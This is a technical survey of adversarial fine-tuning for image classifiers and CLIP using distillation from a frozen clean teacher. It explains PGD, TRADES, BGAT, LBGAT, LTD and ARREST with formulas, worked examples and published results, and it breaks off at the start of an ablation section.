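# Distilling from a frozen clean model during adversarial fine-tuning

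## Adversarial training, its cost in clean accuracy, and distillation

Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, trains a neural network on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and distillation from a frozen clean model aims to recover some of that accuracy. The developer keeps a copy of the original network, trained without attacks, and leaves its weights fixed. The network under training learns to respond to an attacked input as the copy responds to the clean version. Researchers have applied the idea to image classifiers, vision-language encoders such as CLIP, and language models.

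The teacher is the frozen copy, and the student is the network that is trained to be robust and then deployed. Adversarial fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained student on attacked inputs. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test inputs it still classifies correctly under an attack of specified type and strength.

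### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier output a wrong label, and in every network they studied, they found changes that a person could hardly see. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time under noise that made the images barely readable, while adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The usual illustration, which appears again in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), shows a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly and a second picture that looks identical but is mislabeled.

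The reason such small changes suffice is easiest to see in a linear model, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) analyses. If an attacker can change each of n pixel values by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to change every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the weights have average magnitude m, the output shifts by εmn. This shift grows with n, so it can be large even when ε is small, and even a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values.

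The limit ε is the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The permitted images form a small box around the original, and the attacker tries to find one that makes the network fail.

Goodfellow and colleagues' own attack takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it runs as follows:

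1. Start from a random point inside the box around the clean image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the box back to its edge, and return to step 2 until the steps run out.

In symbols, with θ for the network's weights, y for the true label, L for the loss and Π for the projection back into the box,

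$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss here. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 to train on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. PGD is not guaranteed to find the point in the box with the highest loss. But when they restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, and they took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

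### Adversarial training and its cost

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ, and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, PGD attacks each batch of images using the current weights, and the optimiser then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked batch with the true labels. The extra gradient computations make this slow. Network capacity also matters, since small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD sometimes ended up predicting the same class for every image. Even so, *Toward Understanding Adversarial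 Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) describes adversarial training as the most effective empirical defence.

*Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023) reports that WideResNet-34-10, a widened convolutional network common in this research, reaches 95.37% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after standard training and 87.14% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network therefore misclassifies nearly three times as many unperturbed images.

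TRADES, the best-known attempt to manage this cost, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error covers the clean images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error covers the images it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can push them across. TRADES gives each part its own term:

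$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L_{CE}\left(f_\theta(x), y\right) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{KL}\left(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\right)\right].$$

Here f is the network's output, p the class probabilities computed from it, and L_CE the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is large when the true label gets a low probability. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

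$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q agree and grows when q gives little probability to classes that p favours. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), KL(p‖q) is 0.085 and KL(q‖p) is 0.092. Zhang and colleagues allow either order in TRADES.

The first term of TRADES trains on clean images with labels. The second uses no labels, and its attack searches for the image whose prediction differs most from the prediction on the clean image. That difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the attack has to start with a little random noise added to it. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. With a ResNet-18, a smaller network, on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean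 accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

The second term in TRADES compares the student with itself, and both sides of the comparison change during training. The student can therefore shrink this term by making its outputs depend less on the input. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which the outputs stop depending on the input entirely. The data lie on a line cut into strips of width ε, with the two classes alternating. A classifier with no natural errors misclassifies every point under attack, while one that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack. As β grows without limit, TRADES tends to the constant classifier. A fixed reference whose outputs still differ between classes would penalise that solution.

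### Knowledge distillation

Distillation supplies such a reference. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to compress large models into small ones. The small model learns from the large model's class probabilities as well as from the labels. These probabilities, called "soft targets", contain information that labels lack. For example, the large model might assign a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but one still many times larger than its probability of being a carrot.

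A classifier's last layer produces logits, one raw score z per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i(z;T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The temperature T is normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution, so that small probabilities count for more in training. In the common form of the loss, written out in *KDExplainer* (2021), a weight α divides the effort between the labels and the teacher:

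$$\alpha\, L_{CE}\left(p(z^{s}), y\right) + (1-\alpha)\, D_{KL}\left(p(z^{t};T)\,\|\,p(z^{s};T)\right),$$

where s marks the student and t the teacher. Hinton and colleagues also showed that at very high temperatures this amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits, once each set of logits has mean zero. Matching probabilities and matching logits are thus close relatives.

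Distillation can greatly reduce a small network's errors. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, while a smaller one made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. The teacher is larger than the student when distillation is used for compression, but in the methods discussed here the two often have the same architecture and differ in the inputs they receive.

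Adversarial distillation also trains the student on attacked inputs, but its teacher is robust. Lee and Chung study this method, which aims to pass the teacher's robustness to the student, often a smaller network. A clean teacher has little or no robustness to pass on, so the student has to get its robustness from the attacks during training. The clean teacher shows the student how an accurate model responds to clean inputs.

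### How CLIP classifies images

Many of the later methods protect CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector called an embedding. Training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between the embeddings of matching images and texts, and lowered it for mismatched pairs in the same batch.

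To classify an image, the user writes one sentence per class, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding t_k. The image encoder produces an embedding v(x). CLIP then computes the similarity of the image to every sentence, multiplies by a learned scale s, and applies a softmax:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(s\cos(v(x), t_k)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(s\cos(v(x), t_j)\right)}.$$

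The most probable sentence gives the label. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training images from the dataset. The best version reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 object classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

Radford and colleagues point out that the text embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier. An attack succeeds by moving the image embedding towards the wrong sentence. Fine-tuning the image encoder can accidentally do similar harm if it shifts the embeddings of clean images while the text embeddings stay fixed.

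### The general objective

Most of the methods in this field are versions of one formula. Let h_θ be the student's response at some chosen layer and h_θ₀ the frozen model's response at the same layer. Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[a\,L_{CE}\left(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\right) + \lambda\, d\left(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, h_{\theta_0}(x)\right)\right], \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

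where an attack supplies δ, d is a distance and λ its weight. Setting a = 1 keeps a label loss and a = 0 drops it. Suzuki and colleagues keep it. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, drop it, so that their student learns about the classes only through the clean model's logits. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) contains a hybrid: on extra unlabelled images, TRADES takes its reference from a standard-trained model instead of from the student.

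Cui and colleagues explain that clean accuracy benefits, even though the student in this formula never receives a clean image, because the clean image lies inside the attacker's box. Its loss is therefore no larger than the loss at the worst point in the box, so training that brings the student's output at the worst point close to the teacher's answer also keeps its output on the clean image close. This argument is strict only when the attack finds the point where the student's output is farthest from the teacher's answer. If the attack maximises something else, the student's output on the clean image is less tightly constrained.

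The formula does not specify what the attack maximises. Suzuki and colleagues use PGD to maximise the cross-entropy alone, as in plain adversarial training. A TRADES-style attack would instead maximise the distance term, which requires no labels.

The designer also chooses which layer to distill from. Logits determine the prediction directly. The latent representation, the vector at an inner layer (usually the one before the classifier), carries more detail, and for CLIP the natural candidate is the image embedding. The choice of distance depends partly on the layer. KL divergence applies to probabilities, while squared error or an angle suits logits and latent vectors. Unlike squared error, an angle ignores a vector's length.

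The teacher usually receives the clean image, as in the formula, but a method can also give it the attacked image and use that prediction as the target. This target may be wrong, since the teacher is undefended against attacks.

The last setting is λ, which controls how strongly the student is held to the clean model's responses. Suzuki and colleagues set it to 50, but that value is meaningful only relative to their distance, which is at most 1. With a small λ, the method approaches plain adversarial training. A very large λ ties the student to responses that the clean model was never trained to keep stable under attack, and whether a network can reproduce them across the whole box has to be tested empirically.

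### Measuring the result

Robust accuracy depends on the attack that measures it, and PGD can flatter a defence because its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss sometimes make it stall. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore assembled AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a form of PGD that halves its step size when progress slows and resumes from the best point so far.
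- Auto-PGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss built on ratios of logit differences, so that merely rescaling the logits cannot blunt it.
- FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that uses the model's output scores and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any one of its four attacks succeeds. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, it lowered robust accuracy from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The standard-trained WideResNet in Suzuki and colleagues' comparison scores 0%. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. It runs the same way against every model, whereas an adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the particular defence.

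For clean accuracy, a useful yardstick across different models and datasets is the share recovered, meaning the clean accuracy that a method regains over plain adversarial training, divided by what plain adversarial training had lost:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{adversarial}}}{A_{\text{standard}} - A_{\text{adversarial}}}.$$

Suppose a classifier has 94% clean accuracy after standard training and 84% after adversarial training, and a distillation method raises the 84% to 88%. The method recovers 4 of the 10 points lost, or 40%. If clean accuracy with the method were below 84%, the share recovered would be negative.

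The recovered share is meaningful only alongside robust accuracy, because the undefended model would score 100%. It also depends on the baseline. Suzuki and colleagues' adversarially trained network has exactly the clean and AutoAttack accuracies, 87.14% and 44.04%, that Croce and Hein measured on Mądry and colleagues' model. This suggests that Suzuki and colleagues reused those figures instead of retraining the baseline under their own recipe. With 8.23 points lost, each point regained adds about 12 percentage points to the share, so part of an apparent recovery can come from a better training recipe rather than from the teacher.

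## Matching the logits of a clean classifier

Cui and colleagues call their version of the objective Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (BGAT). Its distance is the mean squared error between logits. With K classes, z^s for the student's logits and z^t for the teacher's, training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(z^{s}_k(x+\delta) - z^{t}_k(x)\right)^2\right].$$

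The student's loss contains no labels, but BGAT still needs them because the teacher was trained on them and the attack uses them to find harmful changes to the image.

BGAT introduced the objective but does not use it for fine-tuning. The student starts from random weights, while its teacher is a separate model already trained on clean images.

### A training step with numbers

The student in these experiments is a WideResNet-34-10, and the budget is 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 8/255. One step of BGAT runs as follows:

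1. Draw a batch of 128 images with their labels.
2. Attack the current student with ten PGD steps of size 0.007, using the labels.
3. Run the teacher on the clean images and keep its logits.
4. Run the student on the attacked images.
5. Compute the squared error between the two sets of logits and update the student's weights only.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the picture shows a dog. The teacher's logits for the clean picture are (3, 5, −2), which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.119, 0.880 and 0.001. The student's logits for the attacked picture are (4, 2, 0), so the student predicts "cat" and the attack has worked. The loss is (1² + 3² + 2²)/3, or 4.67.

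The gradient of this loss with respect to each student logit is two-thirds of that logit's difference from the teacher's, which gives (0.67, −2.00, 1.33). Gradient descent raises the dog logit and lowers the other two. If an update closed 60% of each difference, the student's logits would become (3.4, 3.8, −1.2), the prediction would change to "dog", and the loss would fall to 0.75. A real update changes weights that all images share, so progress on any one image is slower and less even.

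Cross-entropy on the label "dog" would instead give the gradient (0.87, −0.88, 0.02). This gradient barely moves the truck logit and never reaches zero, because the probability of "dog" can always get closer to 1. The squared error reaches zero once the student outputs (3, 5, −2), logits that make "cat" a reasonable second guess but not "truck".

### The argument from inherited class boundaries

According to Cui and colleagues, the student inherits the teacher's class boundaries on attacked images. These boundaries carry over to clean images because a clean image's loss cannot exceed the worst loss in its perturbation box.

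For this to work, the worst loss must be small relative to the teacher's margin m, the gap between its two highest logits. The student can predict another class only if its logits close that gap. The smallest change that does so moves each of the two logits by m/2, which gives a mean squared error of m²/(2K). In the example, m is 2 and K is 3, so if the loss stays below 0.67 everywhere in the box, the student gives every image in the box, including the clean one, the teacher's label.

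BGAT's attack maximises cross-entropy against the label, so it does not necessarily find the point with the largest squared error. A student could output (0, 9, −2) for the clean dog and (3.5, 4.5, −2) for the attacked one. The clean image then has the larger squared error, 8.33 against 0.17, even though the attacked image has the higher cross-entropy. The larger error on the clean image does little harm to accuracy, since the student still labels it "dog" by a wide margin.

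More seriously, the argument covers too few images. On CIFAR-100, the BGAT student classifies 67.72% of clean test images correctly but only 30.20% under PGD. For more than a third of the test set, the student is right on the clean image and wrong somewhere in the box. The worst-case loss on those images is too high to guarantee anything about the clean version. Plain adversarial training satisfies the same inequality, with cross-entropy in place of squared error, but reaches only 60.90% clean accuracy, so the box cannot explain why BGAT's clean accuracy is higher.

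The targets are a more plausible explanation for BGAT's gains. Cui and colleagues point out that a clean model may give a dog a 50% chance of being a cat, which is forgivable because some dogs look like cats. An adversarially trained model may confidently call the dog a truck, because attacks can push an image towards any class. The teacher's logits score some wrong classes as more likely than others, whereas labels treat them all the same. This extra information would help on both clean and attacked images, which fits the finding that BGAT improves accuracy on both.

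### Training the teacher alongside the student

A boundary that suits clean images may be hard to keep stable under attack. Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (LBGAT) therefore replaces the frozen teacher with a guide, a second network that starts from random weights and trains at the same time as the student. With z^g for the guide's logits and φ for its weights, the loss is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\left\|z^{s}(x+\delta) - z^{g}(x)\right\|_2^2 + L_{CE}\left(z^{g}(x), y\right)\right].$$

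The squared error now updates both networks. If the teacher in the example were a guide, the squared error would push its dog logit down with a gradient of 2.00, while the label loss would push it up with a gradient of 0.12. The guide's logits change until they are close to what the student can reproduce under attack, and the label loss keeps the guide from losing its ability to distinguish the classes.

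Cui and colleagues compared both methods with plain adversarial training under 20-step PGD. The table uses their standard-trained WideResNet-34-10 as the reference for the share recovered.

| Training | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD | Share recovered | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.76% | 0% | – | 95.80% | 0% | – |
| Plain adversarial | 60.90% | 27.46% | – | 86.82% | 52.87% | – |
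| BGAT | 67.72% | 30.20% | 38% | 89.00% | 55.40% | 24% |
| LBGAT | 66.29% | 34.30% | 30% | 87.08% | 56.60% | 3% |

BGAT regains more clean accuracy, and LBGAT is more robust. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the teacher rather than training it, because the two methods also used different networks. BGAT's frozen teacher was an ensemble of a WideResNet and an InceptionResNetV2, while LBGAT's trained guide was a single ResNet-18. A stronger teacher could account for some or all of BGAT's lead in clean accuracy. The robustness results are from PGD, and the paper reports AutoAttack results, which are several points lower, only for LBGAT.

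Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test of freezing in *AdaGAT*. They trained LBGAT on CIFAR-10 with and without letting the squared error update the guide. When the error updated the guide, the guide's clean accuracy was lower and the student was more robust under 20-step PGD. Even without these updates, the guide was still learning while the student trained, so this comparison does not include a finished, frozen teacher either. But it supports the idea that a student learns robustness more easily from a guide that adapts to it.

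Liu and colleagues then pulled the guide further towards the student with an extra squared-error term that updates only the guide. The student's accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 54.66% with LBGAT to 56.52%, and to 57.10% when they took the square root of the extra term. Raising the weight of the squared-error version from 2.5 to 3 lowered accuracy under PGD to 55.97%. Their tables don't report the student's clean accuracy, so the effect on it is unknown. Improving the student's robustness may not require a less accurate guide. *D2R* (2025) adds a KL term to LBGAT's squared error and reports gains in both the guide's clean accuracy and the student's robustness.

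Cui and colleagues also tried to avoid using a separate guide network by having the guide and the student share convolution weights, with separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 70.03% to 64.89%, and robust accuracy fell by three percentage points.

### Adding the TRADES term

Both methods can also replace the label loss in TRADES, whose second term, with weight β, penalizes differences between the student's outputs on the attacked and clean images. Adding this term lowered clean accuracy much more than it improved robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0 to 6 in LBGAT moved accuracy under PGD from 57.55% to 57.78% and cut clean accuracy from 88.22% to 81.98%. TRADES alone, also with β at 6, scores 84.92% on clean images, so the guide did not preserve clean accuracy here. On CIFAR-100, robustness rose by 2.5 points and clean accuracy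 fell by 9.6 points.

With β at 0, the TRADES term disappears and the loss is the same as that of BGAT or LBGAT alone, but the results differ. On CIFAR-100, BGAT in this form reaches 71.27% clean accuracy and 28.70% under PGD, against 67.72% and 30.20% in the table above. The likely cause is the training attack, since the TRADES attack tries to maximize the change in the student's own predictions and does not use the label. If so, the attack alone adds 3.5 points of clean accuracy and raises BGAT's share recovered from 38% to 58%, with robust accuracy still above that of plain adversarial training.

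### Labels and the choice of distance

Two ablations on CIFAR-10 test the components of the loss. Both use LBGAT with β = 0, so their results apply to BGAT only by analogy.

| Student's loss | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no labels | 88.22% | 57.55% |
| Squared error plus cross-entropy on the labels | 88.35% | 55.50% |
| KL divergence, no labels | 88.00% | 56.10% |

Adding a label loss for the student barely changes clean accuracy but lowers robustness by two points. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the student should get its class boundaries from the guide alone. The result also fits the three-class example, where cross-entropy keeps raising the dog logit long after the student has matched the guide.

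KL divergence does slightly worse than squared error on both measures, and the example suggests why. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the student's logits is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, here (0.75, −0.76, 0.02). The student's truck logit is 2 too high, but its KL gradient is only 0.02 because both networks give "truck" a tiny probability. Its squared-error gradient is 1.33. KL therefore transfers little of the information in the teacher's logits about unlikely classes.

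The same holds in distillation without attacks. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, found that squared error on the logits gave better students than KL. They also show that KL approaches label matching as the temperature falls towards zero, whereas it approaches logit matching at high temperatures.

### Softening the clean model's labels

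Another way to get more out of a clean teacher is to keep the probabilities and raise the temperature. At a temperature of 5, the teacher's answer in the example changes from (0.119, 0.880, 0.001) to (0.35, 0.52, 0.13). *LTD* (2021), short for Low Temperature Distillation, puts such softened answers in place of the labels in TRADES:

$$L_{CE}\left(f_\theta(x),\, p(z^{t}(x);T)\right) + \beta\, D_{KL}\left(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\right).$$

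Here x' is the attacked image. The teacher is a standard-trained network, as in BGAT, but it guides only the student's output on the clean image. It affects the student's output on attacked images indirectly, through the TRADES term.

The student's temperature stays at 1 throughout. This avoids a flaw in defensive distillation, an earlier method that trained the student at a high temperature T and then deployed it at 1. Lowering the temperature after training has the same effect as multiplying the logits by T. The probabilities saturate and the gradients nearly vanish, so gradient attacks stall even though adversarial examples still exist, an effect called gradient masking.

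With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the best temperature, 5, gave 86.20% clean accuracy and 55.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES. The paper's main comparison lists the clean accuracy as 85.63%, so the gain over TRADES is about one of the roughly ten points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

Setting the temperature too high can also destroy robustness. At 12, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 43.85%. At 15, gradient masking returned, and the student scored 94.72% on clean images but 0% under AutoAttack, although its robust accuracy during training had been close to 100%. This would have been the best model in the table if judged only on clean accuracy and the training attack.

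LTD's gains in clean accuracy vary a good deal between datasets. The paper also combines it with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights during training as well as its inputs:

- On CIFAR-100, LTD raised clean accuracy from 60.38% to 64.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.86% to 31.13%.
- On CIFAR-10, it left clean accuracy about where it was (85.21% against 85.36%) and added 0.7 points under AutoAttack. With β lowered to 3, the student reached 87.66% and 56.39%, better than AWP alone on both counts.
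- On ImageNet, where the comparison is with earlier published models and does not involve AWP, a WideResNet-50-2 with LTD reached 42.08% under AutoAttack, 3.9 points above the best earlier model of the same architecture, with clean accuracy 0.4 points lower.

Replacing the clean teacher with a robust one left the CIFAR-10 student below 82% clean accuracy, because an adversarially trained teacher is itself less accurate on clean images.

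### When a clean teacher weakens the student

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) got a much less favourable result in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*. Their loss uses KL divergence at temperature 1 to match the student's outputs on both the clean and the attacked image to the teacher's output on the clean image. They trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of soft label. The table also includes plain adversarial training from the same paper.

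| Source of the targets | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, ordinary labels | 83.38% | 45.83% |
| Clean teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% |
| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% |
| Label smoothing, no teacher | 85.67% | 47.88% |

The clean teacher raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points over plain adversarial training but lowered robustness by 3 points. Label smoothing, which takes a fixed amount of probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over the others, did better than the clean teacher on both measures. With this loss, whatever the clean teacher had learned about similar classes helped less than softening the labels evenly. Zi and colleagues note that the clean teacher's probabilities concentrate on the true class. These probabilities are therefore nearly as hard as labels, so KL transmits little beyond the label itself.

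The closest later test of BGAT's idea suggests that a clean teacher need not do this damage. Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024), in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, use a frozen clean teacher with the same architecture as the student, a ResNet-18. They prefer a clean teacher partly for its price, since training a robust one costs about ten times as much. Their main loss matches logits on clean and attacked images and adds a term, known as logit pairing, that ties the student's two outputs together:

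$$\lambda\left[\mathrm{MSE}\left(z^{s}(x), z^{t}(x)\right) + \mathrm{MSE}\left(z^{s}(x'), z^{t}(x)\right)\right] + \mathrm{MSE}\left(z^{s}(x), z^{s}(x')\right).$$

The training attack maximises the last term, so the student's training uses no labels, even in the attack. All robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack, and the reported scores are averages over three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
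|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.11% | 0% | 76.49% | – |
| Plain adversarial | 84.96% | 47.17% | 56.41% | 22.49% |
| TRADES | 84.09% | 50.26% | 57.23% | 23.83% |
| Logit matching, λ = 0.05 | 81.12% | 50.90% | 52.88% | 22.39% |
| Logit matching, λ = 0.2 | 86.33% | 50.56% | 62.25% | 24.20% |
| Logit matching, λ = 0.4 | 87.71% | 48.97% | 65.12% | 23.32% |

At λ = 0.2, which Al-Najjar and colleagues recommend, the student beats plain adversarial training and TRADES on every measure. It recovers 13% of the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100. Doubling λ raises these shares to 27% and 43%, but the student is then more robust only than plain adversarial training, not TRADES. The larger shares on CIFAR-100 match the pattern in BGAT and LTD. With 100 classes, there are many more pairs of similar classes, so giving each wrong class its own score plausibly helps more.

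A version of this loss that uses KL on the probabilities can be roughly compared with Zi and colleagues' method. At λ = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, it gives 84.71% clean accuracy and 49.46% under AutoAttack, nearly seven points more robust than their student with a clean teacher. Both students are ResNet-18s and both losses use KL. The most obvious difference is the term that ties the student's two outputs together, but the teacher's architecture and the training schedule also differ. Squared error on the logits beats the KL version on CIFAR-10 at every λ tested, but the single most robust student on CIFAR-100 used KL, reaching 25.09% at λ = 0.1.

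Al-Najjar and colleagues also measured how much accuracy varies across classes. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the standard deviation was 6.9 points with logit matching and 9.4 points with plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it was 15.3 and 19.0 points, respectively. These results modestly support the view that the teacher's graded outputs help most with easily confused classes.

Some researchers use a clean and a robust teacher together. The best-known such method, MTARD, reaches high clean accuracy but is rarely the most robust, according to *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024). The two teachers' training signals interfere with each other, so *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) adds two balancing algorithms to keep either teacher from dominating.

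Clean teachers do worst when the goal is certified accuracy, the percentage of images that a model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out every attack within the budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) distils inner-layer features instead of logits. Replacing its robust teacher with a standard-trained one lowered the student's certified accuracy below that of CC-IBP, a certified training method without a teacher.

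## Matching the latent representations of a clean classifier

BGAT constrains the student's class scores but not how the student computes them. ARREST, a method by Suzuki and colleagues, constrains the latent representation from which the last layer computes those scores. The student starts from the clean model's weights instead of random ones, and a loss term penalizes differences between its latent vectors and those of a frozen copy of the clean model. A rule called noisy replay suspends the attack on images whose latent vectors have drifted too far from the copy's.

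### The latent loss

The method splits the network f into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a latent vector, and a classifier g, which turns that vector into logits. Suzuki and colleagues take the vector from the penultimate layer, just before the step that averages each feature over all positions in the image, so it still records where each feature occurs. With θ₀ for the frozen weights, the loss on one image is

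$$L_{CE}\left(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\right) + 50\, d\left(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, h_{\theta_0}(x)\right), \qquad d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|u \cdot v|}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}.$$

The distance d is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Suppose the teacher's vector for a clean dog picture is (3, 4, 0) and the student's vector for the attacked picture is (4, 3, 0). The cosine is 24/25, so the distance is 0.04 and the angle is about 16°. Multiplied by the weight of 50, this distance adds 2.0 to the loss. Cross-entropy reaches 2.0 when the network gives the correct class a probability of only 14%, so at this weight a modest rotation adds as much to the loss as a bad misclassification.

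The student begins as an exact copy of the teacher, so at first the two networks agree on clean images and the latent loss measures only the effect of the attack. The attack takes ten PGD steps of size 2/255 and keeps the perturbation within 8/255. It maximises only the cross-entropy, not the rotation of the latent vector.

The choice of distance matters little. On CIFAR-10, without noisy replay, the angular distance gave 88.52% clean accuracy and 50.20% under AutoAttack. Mean squared error gave 88.34% and 50.06%, and mean absolute error gave 88.31% and 50.13%.

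The teacher's input may matter more. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* also distils latent features. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, its student did better with targets computed on clean images than with targets computed on attacked ones, even though the teacher was robust.

### Noisy replay

Replay comes from continual learning, where a network that is learning a new task also revisits data from an old one so that it does not forget. In ARREST, the old task is classifying clean images and the new one is classifying attacked images. Before each update, the method compares the two networks' vectors for the clean image and chooses the perturbation Δ accordingly:

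$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \delta \ \text{from PGD} & \text{if } d\left(h_\theta(x), h_{\theta_0}(x)\right) \le \tau \\ \text{uniform noise in } [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon] & \text{if } d\left(h_\theta(x), h_{\theta_0}(x)\right) > \tau. \end{cases}$$

The threshold is τ = 1 − cos φ for a chosen angle φ. An angle of 30° gives a threshold of 0.134, and 45° gives 0.293. A lower threshold triggers more replay, which raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness.

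The full procedure is:

1. Train a network on clean images for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). Keep one copy frozen and use another as the student.
2. Draw a batch of 128 images with their labels.
3. For each image, measure the angular distance between the student's and the teacher's vectors for the clean version.
4. If the distance is at most τ, attack the image with PGD. Otherwise, add uniform random noise of the same maximum size.
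5. Compute the loss above with Δ in place of δ, and update the student only.
6. Repeat for 20 epochs, with replay switched on only for the first ten.

Suzuki and colleagues limit replay to the first half of fine-tuning because replay somewhat reduces robustness. The whole procedure takes much less time than adversarial training from scratch. In *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that it took 1,310 seconds on a ResNet-18, including 590 for the clean training, compared with 4,440 seconds for plain adversarial training.

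### What each part contributes

Suzuki and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10. The shares recovered use the first two rows as reference points.

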